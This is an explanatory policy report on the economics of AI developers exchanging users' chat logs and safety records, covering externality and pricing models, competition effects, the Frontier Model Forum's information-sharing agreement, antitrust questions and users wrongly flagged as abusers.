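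A data externality is an effect of one person's data disclosure on other people who did not decide on it. In the line model, the consenting users affect others through A's posted price, even though their records say nothing about anyone else. Disclosure can also harm people by making them easier to predict. If thousands of people in Leeds share conversations about work and illness, a developer can guess a good deal about a neighbour who refused. (People whom a chat names, such as the subscriber's sister, are exposed more directly, as a later section discusses.)

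Choi, Jeon and Kim (2019), in *Privacy and Personal Data Collection with Information Externalities*, study a single website that collects too much data even though its users understand exactly what they are agreeing to. Suppose full exposure does each user $10 of harm, $8 of which would come from other people's disclosures alone. Once everyone else has consented, refusing spares a user only $2, so a $3 discount is enough to win her consent. The website can raise its standard price by $3 beforehand, so the discount costs it nothing. Leaving aside any improvement in the service, each user ends up $10 worse off than if nobody had consented.

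An opt-in rule therefore achieves little in this model if the firm may reward people for opting in. Choi and colleagues find that requiring the same price for everyone works better, though it can fail when the externality is strong. They consider an outright ban for data that reveals a lot about others and isn't essential to the service. They also find that the website collects too little of the data that reveals nothing about other people. Opt-in would likewise achieve little in a log exchange that paid its users in free months, and the exchange would probably attract the users who care least about how predictable their data makes other people.

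*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) shows how the same effect lowers the price of data. In a small example built with the paper's formulas, two users' characteristics have a correlation of 0.9. A platform values each unit of information about either user at 1. The first user values a unit of her privacy at 0.5 and the second values a unit of his at 2, so the platform should ideally learn nothing about the second.

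The second user would want at least 1.00 for her record if the first user weren't selling. Once the first user sells, the platform can predict much of what the second user's record contains, so she will accept 0.44. Her sale also lowers the first user's price, from 0.25 to 0.11. The platform pays 0.55 in total for information worth 1.25 to it, while the two users lose privacy that they value at 1.57. Shutting this market down would make the three better off in total. The low price of 0.44 also makes the second user look as if she cares little about privacy.

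Competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem, and Acemoglu and colleagues find that it can make matters worse. They suggest that a trusted mediator collect everyone's data, remove whatever would help predict information about people who refuse to share theirs, and pass on the rest. But the mediator would need the refusers' data, and they would have to trust it. Removing this information is also much harder in conversations than in a table of numbers, because a person's wording may still reveal a deleted fact.

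One user's sharing can also benefit others. *The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) models a company that buys data from users and sells it to a seller who sets prices. Users also see the pooled data and learn from it how much they would like the product. Sharing benefits them on balance only if what each user already knows about her own tastes is less than a quarter of what the pooled data reveals. A newcomer to AI assistants might meet that condition, but someone who has subscribed for two years probably wouldn't.

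Suppose all users have the same tastes but each knows them only roughly, with errors as large as the variation in tastes. A single user would receive 0.19 for her data, in the model's units. A hundred users would receive 0.004 in total, because each record adds almost nothing to the other 99. The seller would pay up to 24.75 for the collection and use it to set prices that leave each user 0.13 worse off, even after counting what she learns. A low payment for data therefore doesn't show that sharing it is harmless to users.

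Removing names solves only part of this problem. Bergemann and colleagues find that when users are alike, the company prefers to remove identities, because users then demand less payment for their data and the seller still learns what price the market will accept. In a large market, the company prefers to keep enough information for the seller to charge different groups different prices. A de-identified log exchange would prevent some personalised prices, but it could still help a seller charge more to groups such as students or people with a chronic illness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the remedy has to limit what companies infer, for instance by forbidding certain uses, removing the details that make the inference possible, or adding enough statistical noise to hide any one person's contribution. For a log exchange, forbidding uses looks the most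 practical, since the details that predict income or illness are often what makes a conversation useful for training.

### Bargaining as a group

Bergemann and colleagues mention consumer groups or unions as a possible remedy, since a union would take into account the losses that each member's disclosure imposes on the others. A union of AI users might negotiate one set of terms and accept or refuse it on behalf of all its members.

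In the line model, a union would need little power over its members. It could recommend that those who strongly prefer A refuse. If they expect each other to follow the advice, A posts 0.5 and none of them gains by ignoring it. Because the outcome depends on what they expect of each other, a trusted public recommendation might be enough.

Prediction is harder to deal with. In the example with two users, a union would demand at least 1.57 for both records, and the platform would decline because they are worth only 1.25 to it. The platform could then offer the first user alone slightly more than 0.25. She would gain by selling, and her record would reveal information about the second user. A union could prevent this only if it could bind its members or pay them not to sell, and even then, people who never joined could still sell.

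A union would also have little to win. If the product doesn't improve, sharing creates value in the line model only by moving people to the assistant that suits them better, which is worth 1/16 per user on average. If *t* is $20, that is $1.25 a month, and the developers will want part of it. Avoiding the equilibrium with a cut-off of 0.10 is worth more than twice as much, at 0.14 per user, so a union would be most useful for protecting users from bad terms. If shared logs made both assistants much better, there would be more to bargain over, though a user's gain would still depend on the price she paid afterwards.

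Members' interests would also conflict. Compared with sharing only the records of users between 1/4 and 1/2, full sharing saves each user in the right half 0.5 and makes no difference to those between 1/4 and 1/2. Users in the left quarter lose 0.25 each on average. A union that decided by majority vote would ask for full sharing, leaving the left quarter worse off unless the users who gained compensated them. The developers would refuse anyway, because full sharing lowers their joint profit.

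### Prices, advertisements and usage limits in AI products

The line model depends on personalised prices, which AI assistants mostly don't have yet. Developers sell consumer subscriptions at a posted price for each plan, and there is no good public evidence that they set a separate price for each subscriber. Large businesses negotiate individual terms, but their logs would mostly stay outside an exchange. Companies in other industries also often set prices for groups. Bergemann and colleagues cite Uber and Amazon, which say that they vary prices by place and time but don't set them for individuals.

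A developer could personalise in less visible ways. It could offer a free month only to subscribers whose logs suggest that they are about to cancel. It could also set a lower message limit for a user who seems unlikely to leave, or give her a cheaper model, and she would have trouble noticing because she can't see what others get. Outsiders can't easily check whether any developer already does this.

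Personalised advertising already exists, including in ChatGPT. It doesn't change what a user pays for the assistant, but it is close to the arrangement Bergemann and colleagues describe, with the assistant as the data holder and a shop as the seller. The harm could then be a higher price for a holiday or an insurance policy. If developers exchanged logs and a user had accepted personalised advertisements on one assistant, another assistant might use the same conversations to choose what to show her.

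The line model's results depend on personalised prices. Without them, both firms post a price of 1 whatever they know about individual users, so giving A a list of users' positions changes nothing. Each firm earns 0.5, and user welfare is v − 5/4. Users are worse off than when B alone sets personalised prices, because B's discounts then force A to post a lower price. A ban on personalised prices would therefore protect some users from a harmful exchange, but it could also end discounts that benefit others.

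A narrower rule would keep a rival's records from the people who set prices and limits, as competition law may require anyway, and from those who choose advertisements. Developers would lose little by following it while they charge everyone on a plan the same price. The rule would also help users decide sensibly whether to consent. If a user's terms don't depend on whether she or anyone else agrees, she can weigh her privacy against a better assistant without having to guess what millions of other people will do.

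## How sharing can weaken the incentive to compete without any agreement

An exchange of logs can affect prices even if rivals' pricing teams never see the logs. Developers compete for users partly to get their logs, and an exchange changes how much those logs are worth to the developer that collects them. If they are worth less, each developer may cut prices less, offer fewer free messages or spend less on its model. Economists call this a softening of competition. It doesn't require collusion, since each developer is responding to its own incentives, so a competition authority would have to judge the exchange by its effects.

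### Why a user is worth less when her data will be shared

*Behavior-Based Personalized Pricing* (Choe, Matsushima and Tremblay, 2022) extends the line model of the previous section to two periods. In the first period, neither firm knows anything about users, so each posts one price and learns the positions of the people who buy from it. In the second, each firm sets personalised prices for those people and one price for everyone else. Before the first period, the firms can commit to share everything they learn with each other.

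Without that commitment, a firm that wins a user today gains knowledge that its rival won't have tomorrow, so both firms charge almost nothing for the product in the first period. In the table, the worst possible match again costs a user $20.

| | No sharing | Sharing agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| First-period prices | $4.29 and $1.43 | $20 and $20 |
| Each firm's two-period profit, per user in the market | $6.33 and $7.45 | $15 and $15 |
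| Average user's two-period cost, including mismatch | $17.62 | $33.33 |

Sharing makes the second period more competitive because both firms can then bid for every user. The average user gains $1.43 in that period but loses $17.14 in the first.

The timing of the commitment is essential. If the firms decide only after the first period, they refuse to share, because sharing would then bring them more competition and nothing in return. They also have no reason to share if many people buy from neither firm at first. The model covers only data used to set prices, and AI developers mostly don't yet set prices user by user.

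Sharing data that improve the product can also weaken the incentive to compete. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, model an incumbent that has learned all it can from its users and an entrant that still has to learn. The entrant may sell below cost to get users and their data. It has less reason to do so if it expects to receive the incumbent's data anyway.

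Suppose the incumbent's data make its product worth $12 more per period to each user, and the entrant could learn as much by serving the market for one period. Apart from data, the entrant's product is worth $5 more. A dollar next period is worth 50 cents now. Once it had caught up, the entrant could earn $5 per user every period. Those future earnings are worth $5 today, so it will sell at up to $5 below cost. The incumbent can keep its users only by offering them as good a deal.

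Now suppose the entrant will receive the incumbent's data after one period. It stops selling below cost, the incumbent raises its price, and users lose $5. From the second period on, the entrant wins the market and competition leaves users $2 better off per period than without sharing. Those later gains are worth only $2 today, so users lose $3 overall.

If the entrant's product is only $3 better, users gain $3, because the entrant wasn't offering much of a subsidy to begin with. In this example, sharing harms users once the entrant's advantage exceeds $4. Total welfare rises in both cases, since the better product eventually wins. For AI assistants, the closest thing to selling below cost is a generous free tier. A developer with a good model but few users would have the most reason to offer one.

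### When a rival becomes a supplier

Sharing can also give one company a stake in another's success. *The Strategic Value of Data Sharing in Interdependent Markets* (Bhargava, Dubus and colleagues, 2025) studies a large company that has one market to itself and enters a second, where a specialist already sells. For example, the developer of a general assistant might launch a tool for drafting legal letters, competing with a specialist whose logs would also improve the general assistant.

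1. The specialist shares its logs, and the general assistant improves with every letter that the specialist's customers write.
2. If the large developer improves its own legal tool, it takes customers from the specialist and receives fewer logs. It therefore invests less in that tool.
3. The specialist faces a weaker competitor, so it invests more and sells more.
4. Its extra sales produce more logs, which make up for some of what the large developer gave up in legal letters.

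The second step makes sharing profitable for the specialist. If neither company changed its investment, sharing would only strengthen the specialist's competitor and lower the specialist's profit.

The size of the effect depends on how much a unit of data from one market adds to what people will pay in the other. In the model, when this value is 0.2 and demand is equal in both markets, the large developer improves its legal tool 5.5% less than it would without sharing. The specialist sells 5.8% more and its profit rises by 12.5%, while the large developer's profit rises by 2.6%. Consumer surplus falls by 1.1% for users of legal tools and rises by 3.3% for users of the general assistant. Above about 0.31, users lose in both markets because the large developer also improves its main product less.

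The losses to users are small, and the result depends on data from one market being useful in another. Two general assistants that compete for the same people would have less reason to hold back, since they often win users from each other. The danger is greater between a general developer and one that specialises in law, medicine or coding. In the model, the specialist does best by sharing all its data, and would do so without payment.

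### Letting the other company pay for data

A developer that expects to receive data may also spend less on getting its own. *Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (Taitler, Madmon and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a publisher and an AI platform. The platform could pay experts 0.32, where 1 is the revenue from all users, to reproduce everything the publisher offers, and the publisher would lose its whole audience. If the publisher instead gives the platform 68% of its data, the platform no longer finds the rest worth buying, and the publisher keeps 32% of users. Even if the publisher paid the platform 0.1 per unit of data shared, it would end up with 0.252 instead of nothing, and the platform would have 0.748 instead of 0.68. But the platform's users would get a product built on 68% of the data the platform would otherwise have had.

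Tong and Manea examine the same problem when companies gather data by using their products. Their main examples are robots and self-driving vehicles, but an AI developer does something similar when it uses its computing capacity to serve people. In their model, two identical firms each decide how many machines to deploy in the first period. Output per machine in the second period, η(*N*), depends on *N*, the number of machines whose data the firm has learned from. *N* is the size of the firm's own fleet under separate learning and of both fleets combined under pooled learning.

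Suppose each firm would deploy *x* machines without pooling, and neither can expand later. If the price of output is fixed, pooling raises early deployment when

[η(2x) − η(x)] + x[η′(2x) − η′(x)] > 0

The first bracket is what the rival's data add to each machine's output, which makes machines more valuable. The second is negative and measures how much less a firm learns from its own data when it already has the rival's (η′ is the gain from one more machine's data).

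The table compares two learning curves. Learning continues well beyond 10 machines on the first, η(N) = 1 + 6N/(N + 20), but is nearly complete at 10 on the second, η(N) = 1 + 2.22(1 − 0.1^(N/10)). Output sells for 1 per unit, and the two periods count equally. The cost of machines rises with the square of their number and is set so that each firm deploys 10 without pooling.

| | Learning continues | Learning runs out |
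|---|---|---|
| Output per machine, own data from 10 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Output per machine, pooled data from 20 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Result of the test | +0.42 | −0.26 |
| Each firm's fleet with pooling | 11.1 | 9.4 |
| Fleet that would maximise joint profit | 12.8 | 9.6 |

When the firms pool their data, each runs a smaller fleet than would best serve their joint interest, because neither counts the benefit its data bring to the other. Pooling still raises both firms' profits here, but only because the extra output doesn't lower the price.

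Now let the price be *a* minus total output, and keep the fleets at 10 machines each. On the first curve, pooling raises total output in the second period from 60 to 80. If *a* is 180, the firms' joint revenue rises from 7,200 to 8,000. If *a* is 125, it falls from 3,900 to 3,600. Tong and Manea's general condition for pooling to pay, when the price falls by *b* for each extra unit and each firm has *K* machines, is

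b < a/(2K[η(2K) + η(K)])

Here *b* is 1, so *a* must exceed 140 for pooling to be profitable. This is the same as requiring that a 1% fall in price would increase sales by more than 1% over the relevant range. Consumer surplus in that period rises from 1,800 to 3,200 in both markets, so the firms in the smaller market would reject a deal that greatly benefits users.

Competition can also reverse the effect on early deployment. With *a* at 180 and costs again set so that each firm would deploy 10 machines alone, pooling cuts each fleet to about 8.9, even on the curve where learning continues. This happens because each machine's data now also increase the rival's later output, which pushes the price down. Users get about 11% less output in the first period and 14% more in the second. In this case, the loss from weaker early competition is smaller than the gain from better technology.

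### Could sharing keep a market competitive?

The argument so far assumes that two firms would keep competing if they didn't share data. *Competing with Big Data* (Prüfer and Schottmüller, 2021) argues that in data-driven markets they often don't. In the paper's model, two firms repeatedly decide how much to invest in quality, and the one with more users can improve its product more cheaply because it has more data. A small lead therefore grows until almost everyone uses the same product, which economists call tipping. The smaller firm then gives up on innovation because the leader can match any improvement at lower cost, and the leader no longer needs to innovate much either.

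If the firms share their data, both face the same cost of improving quality, so a lead no longer helps a firm extend it. Prüfer and Schottmüller find that the leader's incentive to innovate doesn't decline. Sharing may raise or lower welfare overall, but it is likely to help when data make a large difference to the cost of innovation.

Tipping in their model depends on quality having no upper limit. If there were a limit, the leader would eventually run out of improvements and the smaller firm could catch up. In *Data-enabled learning*, an article for policymakers, Hagiu and Wright doubt that data give such lasting power. They point out that the benefits of more data often run out after relatively few customers, and like Abbott and Marar, they think challengers can find substitutes for a leader's data. Other laboratories overtook GPT-4 quickly, which supports their view, at least for the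 early years of AI assistants.

Hagiu and Wright find that the firm which creates the most value over time wins even if it starts with less data, but this result depends on firms being able to subsidise users. They note in their 2020 paper that if every price were fixed at zero, users would choose whichever product was better today, and the market could settle on a firm that creates less value over time. This is a risk with free AI assistants, because a challenger can raise usage limits but can't easily pay people to switch. The argument for sharing is therefore stronger for free assistants than for subscriptions. It is also stronger for a developer that would otherwise stop competing than for one that is already gaining users.

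### When forced sharing helps users

In *Digital Ecosystems and Data Regulation*, Rhodes, Zhou and Zhou (2026) model firms that compete on both price and quality. One large company sells products in many markets and uses data from each market to improve its products in the others. It faces a different specialist in each market. Their examples of such a company include Google, with OpenAI as one of its specialist rivals.

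If a regulator makes the large company share its data for free, the specialists sell more and invest more in quality, but they also charge more. The large company sells less, so it invests less, and it has less reason to keep prices low in order to collect data. Users gain only if the specialists' extra sales lead to enough innovation.

The next table works out two cases that Rhodes and colleagues illustrate. In both, the shared data help the specialists and the large company about equally. Surplus is measured in units where 1 is the strongest preference any user has for one product over the other.

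| | Specialists much better at innovating | Large company much better at innovating |
|---|---|---|
| Large company's market share | Falls from 45% to 10% | Falls from 95% to 79% |
| Large company's investment in quality | Falls by 78% | Falls by 17% |
| Specialists' investment in quality | Rises by 65% | Quadruples from almost nothing |
| Average user's surplus, free sharing | Rises by 0.17 | Falls by 0.33 |
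| Average user's surplus, paid sharing | Rises by 0.45 | Rises by 0.28 |

In the second case, the large company's product gets noticeably worse, but its price falls by less than 3%. The specialists charge four times as much as before, yet a regulator that looked only at market shares would think the policy had worked.

The last row assumes that the specialists pay for the data and the payment rises with the large company's sales. Each new user then also earns the large company revenue from data, so it cuts its price and keeps investing as it did before sharing. Rhodes and colleagues prove that some payment scheme of this kind always leaves users better off than no sharing. Their proof doesn't account for privacy, and TSE's *Should tech giants be forced to share data?* (2026), an interview with Rhodes, acknowledges that paying for data encourages companies to collect more of it.

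They also consider specialists that pool data among themselves. The large company may respond by cutting its prices to take users, and therefore data, from the pool. If all markets are alike and the value of data grows in proportion to its amount, a free pool helps its members only when the large company has less than half of each market. Small AI developers that pool their logs to catch up with a dominant one could therefore set off a price war that they lose. Users might welcome the lower prices, but the specialists would have less reason to invest.

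### Terms that limit the harm

An exchange can avoid much of this harm by covering only old data, fixing the volume, setting an end date or requiring payment. With the first three, the models improve less. The table shows how much less after three years for two equal developers, using the earlier learning curve with an error rate of 5% + 10%/√n. Each developer has one unit of logs when they sign and collects one more unit each year.

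| Terms | Units each can learn from | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| No exchange | 4 | 10.0% |
| Old data only | 5 | 9.5% |
| Fixed volume of half a unit a year | 5.5 | 9.3% |
| All data, ending after one year | 6 | 9.1% |
| All data, with payment | 8 | 8.5% |

An exchange limited to logs collected before anyone expected it can't have reduced competition for the users who produced them. Users gained after signing remain as valuable as before. But the shared logs become less useful as they age. The developers keep 63% of the possible improvement after one year but only 36% after three, and the logs don't cover new products or recent events. A second exchange would weaken the incentive to compete if the developers expected it. A rolling delay, such as sharing everything once it is a year old, protects competition less, because each developer still knows that its rival will eventually get the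 data.

The table may also overstate the benefit of the open-ended exchange, because it assumes that developers collect the same amount of data whatever they have agreed. If expecting each other's logs led them to collect half as much, each would have five units after three years, the same as if they shared only old data.

If a developer shares a fixed number of records per task, as competition law may require anyway, winning another user doesn't increase what its rival receives. The rival also has no reason to hold back so that the sender can grow, because that growth brings it no extra data. But the rival still gets data it didn't pay to collect, so fixing the volume does less about free-riding. How much quality is lost compared with full pooling depends on the learning curve. In the Tong and Manea example, half of the rival's data provides 76% of the gain from pooling if learning has nearly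 levelled off, but 57% if it continues.

If developers know when the exchange will end, they have reason to compete for the users whose logs they will keep to themselves afterwards. An end date also keeps one company from relying indefinitely on another's data. In the table, ending after one year preserves 63% of the possible improvement at the three-year mark, and that share falls as new logs accumulate. The date has to be believable, because if both developers expect to renew, they will behave much as they would under a permanent exchange.

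Payment for data needn't reduce quality, and in Rhodes and colleagues' model it restores the incentive to attract users. But in practice, a high price would lead a small developer to buy less data and improve its model less. The company receiving the data should pay for it. In Taitler and colleagues' model, both companies gain only when the sharer pays instead, because the sharer is paying to face a less ambitious competitor.

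Fixing the volume of data also stops payment from rewarding competition, because a developer that can sell only a set number of records is paid no more when it wins another user. Payment that rises with the amount of data is probably better if the main danger is that developers will stop spending to attract users. If one company might come to depend on another's sales, a fixed volume is safer, though both companies' models then improve more slowly.

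## Sharing records of misuse, attacks and model failures

A safety-relevant record documents misuse, an attack, a harmful answer or a model failure so that developers can prevent a recurrence. Suppose a developer discovers that someone is using its assistant to run a romance fraud, and closes his account. He can open an account the same afternoon with a competitor that knows nothing about him. If the developer doesn't share its record of the misuse, the fraud continues, whereas withholding an ordinary log only denies a rival a chance to improve.

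The developers' interests also conflict less. A rival that learns about the fraud gets better at catching fraud but no better at writing letters or code, so the sender gives up little of its lead. A serious incident can also damage the whole industry's reputation. In September 2026, amid widespread alarm about AI in general, OpenAI said it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026).

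Some incidents help competitors, such as a leak that sends one company's customers to another. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) points out that a firm that profits from a rival's breach has a reason to keep its security knowledge to itself.

Misuse records also lose their value quickly. Waiting a year to share ordinary logs would reduce the competition problem and make the logs only modestly less useful. The same delay would make misuse records much less useful, because a fraudster would have changed accounts many times by then.

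### When sharing replaces a developer's own spending

Gordon and colleagues studied American organisations through which companies exchange information about security breaches. In their model, a firm spends *x* on security and shares a fraction θ of what it learns. The chance of a breach, P, depends on the firm's own spending and on what it receives from the other firm. If a breach would cost firm *i* an amount L, the firm chooses its spending to minimise

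P(x_i, θ_j x_j) × L + x_i

In the simplest case, a dollar's worth of shared knowledge protects an AI developer as much as a dollar of its own spending. Suppose an incident costs a developer 100, and the chance of an incident is 1/(1 + *z*), where *z* is the developer's own spending plus the value of the knowledge it receives. Without sharing, each of two developers spends 9 and has a 10% chance of an incident. If each shares half of what it learns, each spends 6 and receives the equivalent of 3.

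| | A spends | B spends | Chance of an incident, each | A's total cost | B's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 9 | 9 | 10% | 19 | 19 |
| Both share half | 6 | 6 | 10% | 16 | 16 |
| Only B shares half | 4.5 | 9 | 10% | 14.5 | 19 |
| Both share half and set spending jointly | 7.5 | 7.5 | 8.2% | 15.7 | 15.7 |

When both developers share records, they save money, but incidents are as likely as before. They also spend less than would be best for the two of them together, because each ignores how its spending benefits the other.

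Free-riding then undermines the exchange. If A stops sharing, B has to raise its spending from 6 to 9, and half of what B learns still reaches A. A's total cost falls to 14.5, while B's is 19 whether or not it shares, so a small expense or legal worry is enough to make B stop too. Gordon and colleagues conclude that firms left to choose will share nothing. The little evidence they had on actual behaviour was consistent with this. In a 2002 survey they cite, about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified one of the industry sharing centres.

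Sharing can improve safety more if a rival's records reveal attacks that the developer's own staff would have missed. Gordon and colleagues model such a case by setting the chance of a breach at 1/[(1 + own spending) × (1 + what the firm receives)]. With the same loss of 100 and half of everything shared, each developer halves its spending to about 4.5, yet the chance of an incident falls from 10% to 5.5%. In another of their examples, the firm cuts its spending so far that a breach becomes slightly more likely (0.194% instead of 0.185%), though the firm is still better off overall.

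That last possibility matters more for AI misuse than for a company guarding its own files, because L includes only the developer's losses. Victims of romance fraud, for example, bear most of the harm. Developers could therefore save money by sharing while the public became less safe.

To stop free-riding, Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each member for the other's actual losses and paying each a fixed sum. In the example, A would pay 100 whenever B had an incident and would receive about 7 regardless. A would then want to share everything, and the payments would cancel out on average. But whoever ran the scheme would need to know each member's losses and how well its defences work, which AI developers would be reluctant to reveal. A simpler rule would be to send nothing to members that share nothing. A's costs would then be 16 if it shared and 19 if it didn't, so it would keep sharing,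 although it could still send its least useful records.

### When sharing adds to it

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) reaches a more hopeful conclusion by including customers in its model. Two firms choose how much to invest in security and how much security information to share, and then set prices. Customers buy more from a firm they think is secure, and they are reassured if they know it is learning from a competitor. But sharing may also drive customers away if news of a firm's breaches leaks.

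If the reassurance is strong enough, one firm's sharing leads the other to share more and invest more, partly because sharing softens price competition. Suppose each developer sells 100 − 2 × its own price + its rival's price units, and each unit costs 10 to supply. Both charge 40 and earn 1,800. Now A shares records that raise demand for B's product by 6 units at any given price, while leaks reduce demand for A's product by 1 unit. B raises its price to 41.5, which lets A charge slightly more too, and A's profit rises to 1,816 even though it receives no records in return.

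The result changes if the records reduce a cost that B pays on every sale. If they cut B's unit cost from 10 to 7, B lowers its price to 38.4 and A's profit falls to 1,752. AI developers have costs of this kind because they run automated checks on conversations. But shared records would probably make those checks more accurate rather than much cheaper, so the first case seems to fit them better.

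Gal-Or and Ghose also find that firms share more when their products are close substitutes, because they then gain more from softer price competition. The models of pooled training data predicted the opposite. Sharing raises the prices users pay but also raises total welfare, and firms share less than would be best for society. Gal-Or and Ghose therefore favour letting firms coordinate on security, provided they don't also coordinate on prices.

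Whether sharing replaces security spending or encourages it depends largely on whether customers notice the sharing. A bank choosing an AI supplier may well ask how the supplier learns about new threats, but someone using a free assistant almost certainly doesn't know whether its developer exchanges misuse records with anyone. For consumer products, then, Gordon and colleagues' model probably fits better, and developers have a weaker incentive to share than they suggest in public.

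### Signed, reported and proposed

The firmest arrangement operates through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as its director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June. All six signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists the three kinds of information it covers: weaknesses in models and safeguards, threats (including who may be behind them), and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example through biological weapons or cyberattacks.

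The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have used the agreement to exchange information, including security vulnerabilities, collections of prompts that defeat safeguards, and improved safety protocols. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) credits the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements" but gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much each member contributes or whether any free-ride.

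The evidence for the exchange on copying comes from press reports. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese companies that copy their models, according to *Frontier Model Forum*, an online article about geopolitical risk. This kind of copying, called distillation, means training a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers.

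In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, and both published their results that August. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the companies discussed a binding agreement on mutual testing early in 2026. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) summarised the proposed terms in *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. Each company would have had access to the other's commercial models but not to unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data from the tests.

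OpenAI and Anthropic's talks about testing each other's models reached the contract stage, but they never signed an agreement, and the reasons are unknown, according to Ehsan (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, an article for investors that relays a podcast. Ehsan suspects that lawyers saw two dangers: a company that released a model after a rival's written warning would create evidence against itself, and a tester could use the model's answers to train a copy. The proposed agreement's promise not to keep data would have reduced the danger of copying, if each side believed the other. Mutual testing has a clear advantage over exchanging logs because testers can write their own prompts and don't need users' conversations.

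The Standards Authority for Frontier AI is still a plan. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that they are copying FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, but the companies haven't said what it could do to a member that broke them. (A later section asks whether such a body could check promises about data.)

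The Frontier Model Forum wants to keep reporting an incident to an authority separate from telling competitors about it. It argues that firms will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report. The companies making this argument would themselves have to report, but Gordon and colleagues' model, in which even a small extra burden can end an exchange, supports it. The drawback of separation is that several developers might know about a serious problem while no public official does.

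### Is an antitrust exemption necessary?

OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that the company saw no need for an antitrust waiver to coordinate with Anthropic and Google on safety, and pointed to airlines as a precedent, according to Claims Journal. Schnabel and Crane (2026) argue in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* that legislation would help, because antitrust law might otherwise deter legitimate cooperation. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill.

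Lehane may be right about what the law allows, and companies' lawyers may still advise caution because nobody has tested it. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* describes the same problem among firms that withhold security information for fear of breaking privacy or antitrust law. An exchange limited to attack records, with no prices or product plans, would probably pass the competition tests described earlier without an exemption.

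Agreeing on how fast to develop AI is much riskier than sharing these records. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that such an agreement would need an antitrust waiver, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company wouldn't wait for one. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that both statements now appear in the consumers' lawsuit over an alleged slowdown. Discussing misuse records and the pace of development at the same meetings would make the exchange of records harder to defend.

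### Whose data the records contain

Some safety-relevant records need no personal data, while others are useless without it.

| Record | What a rival needs from it | Whose data it may contain |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness in a safeguard | The type of weakness and a test for it | The person who found it, usually removable |
| Dangerous capability | Results of the developer's own tests | Usually nobody |
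| Harmful answer | The type of request and what went wrong | The user, and people she mentioned |
| Suspected abuser | Details that match his account elsewhere | The suspect, his victims, and people who share his device or address |
| Copying of a model | Signs of coordinated use | Account holders, mostly businesses |

Consent can work for sharing conversations in which a model gave a harmful answer. A user who reports bad advice about her illness isn't suspected of misuse, so the developer can ask her before showing the conversation to a competitor. If she refuses, the developer's staff can usually make up a conversation with the same fault.

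Opt-in consent can't work for suspected abusers. Asking them would warn them, and they would refuse. Any who had agreed when they opened their accounts could withdraw. The developer therefore needs another legal basis. In Europe the obvious candidate is legitimate interests, which requires weighing the developer's reasons against the person's rights. OpenAI's clause on "industry peers" already covers fraud and safety. But dropping consent removes the user's main protection, so the developer has to add others, such as strict limits on what data it sends, who may see the data and how long they may keep it.

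Developers disagree about how much data they need to keep to detect abuse. *OpenAI прагне перевершити Anthropic за допомогою нових засобів захисту конфіденційності клієнтів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, an automated system that looks for misuse across several conversations without storing customers' data. Anthropic, by contrast, has a 30-day retention rule for its most capable models. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) finds that more companies are looking to open models for guaranteed control of their data. A developer that keeps no conversations has little to share except its system's verdict. Not storing them protects most users' privacy, but someone who disputes the verdict has no record to point to.

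### Users flagged by mistake

Even accurate checks can flag more innocent people than abusers, because abusers are rare. Suppose a developer has 100 million users, including 10,000 abusers. Its automated checks catch 90% of the abusers and wrongly flag one in a thousand of the other users, so they flag 9,000 abusers and about 100,000 innocent people. Human reviewers then clear 95% of the innocent people and mistakenly clear 5% of the abusers. The final list has 8,550 abusers and about 5,000 innocent people, so more than a third of the people on it are innocent.

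Without sharing, a user whom one developer blocks by mistake can move to another, as an abuser can. If developers share lists of blocked users and act on them automatically, the innocent user loses access to every major assistant at once. A freelance programmer could lose her income. The block could also harm a novelist or a security researcher, whose ordinary work can look like misuse.

A receiving developer should therefore treat a shared flag as a reason to look at an account, and block the account only on evidence of its own. The developer that shared the flag should tell the user that she was flagged and that her details were shared, though it may need to wait during an investigation. She should be able to appeal to a person who can see the evidence. If she wins, the sender should pass the correction to every company that received the flag, so it must keep a list of recipients. Flags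 should also expire, since a user's behavior can change and an account can pass to someone else.

The Frontier Model Forum mentions intellectual property protection and antitrust compliance in its public accounts of the exchange, but not notice or appeal for users. Its members may have such procedures internally. Few users would need them if members mostly share weaknesses and test results, but the Forum also lists "threat actor profiling" as a permitted use.

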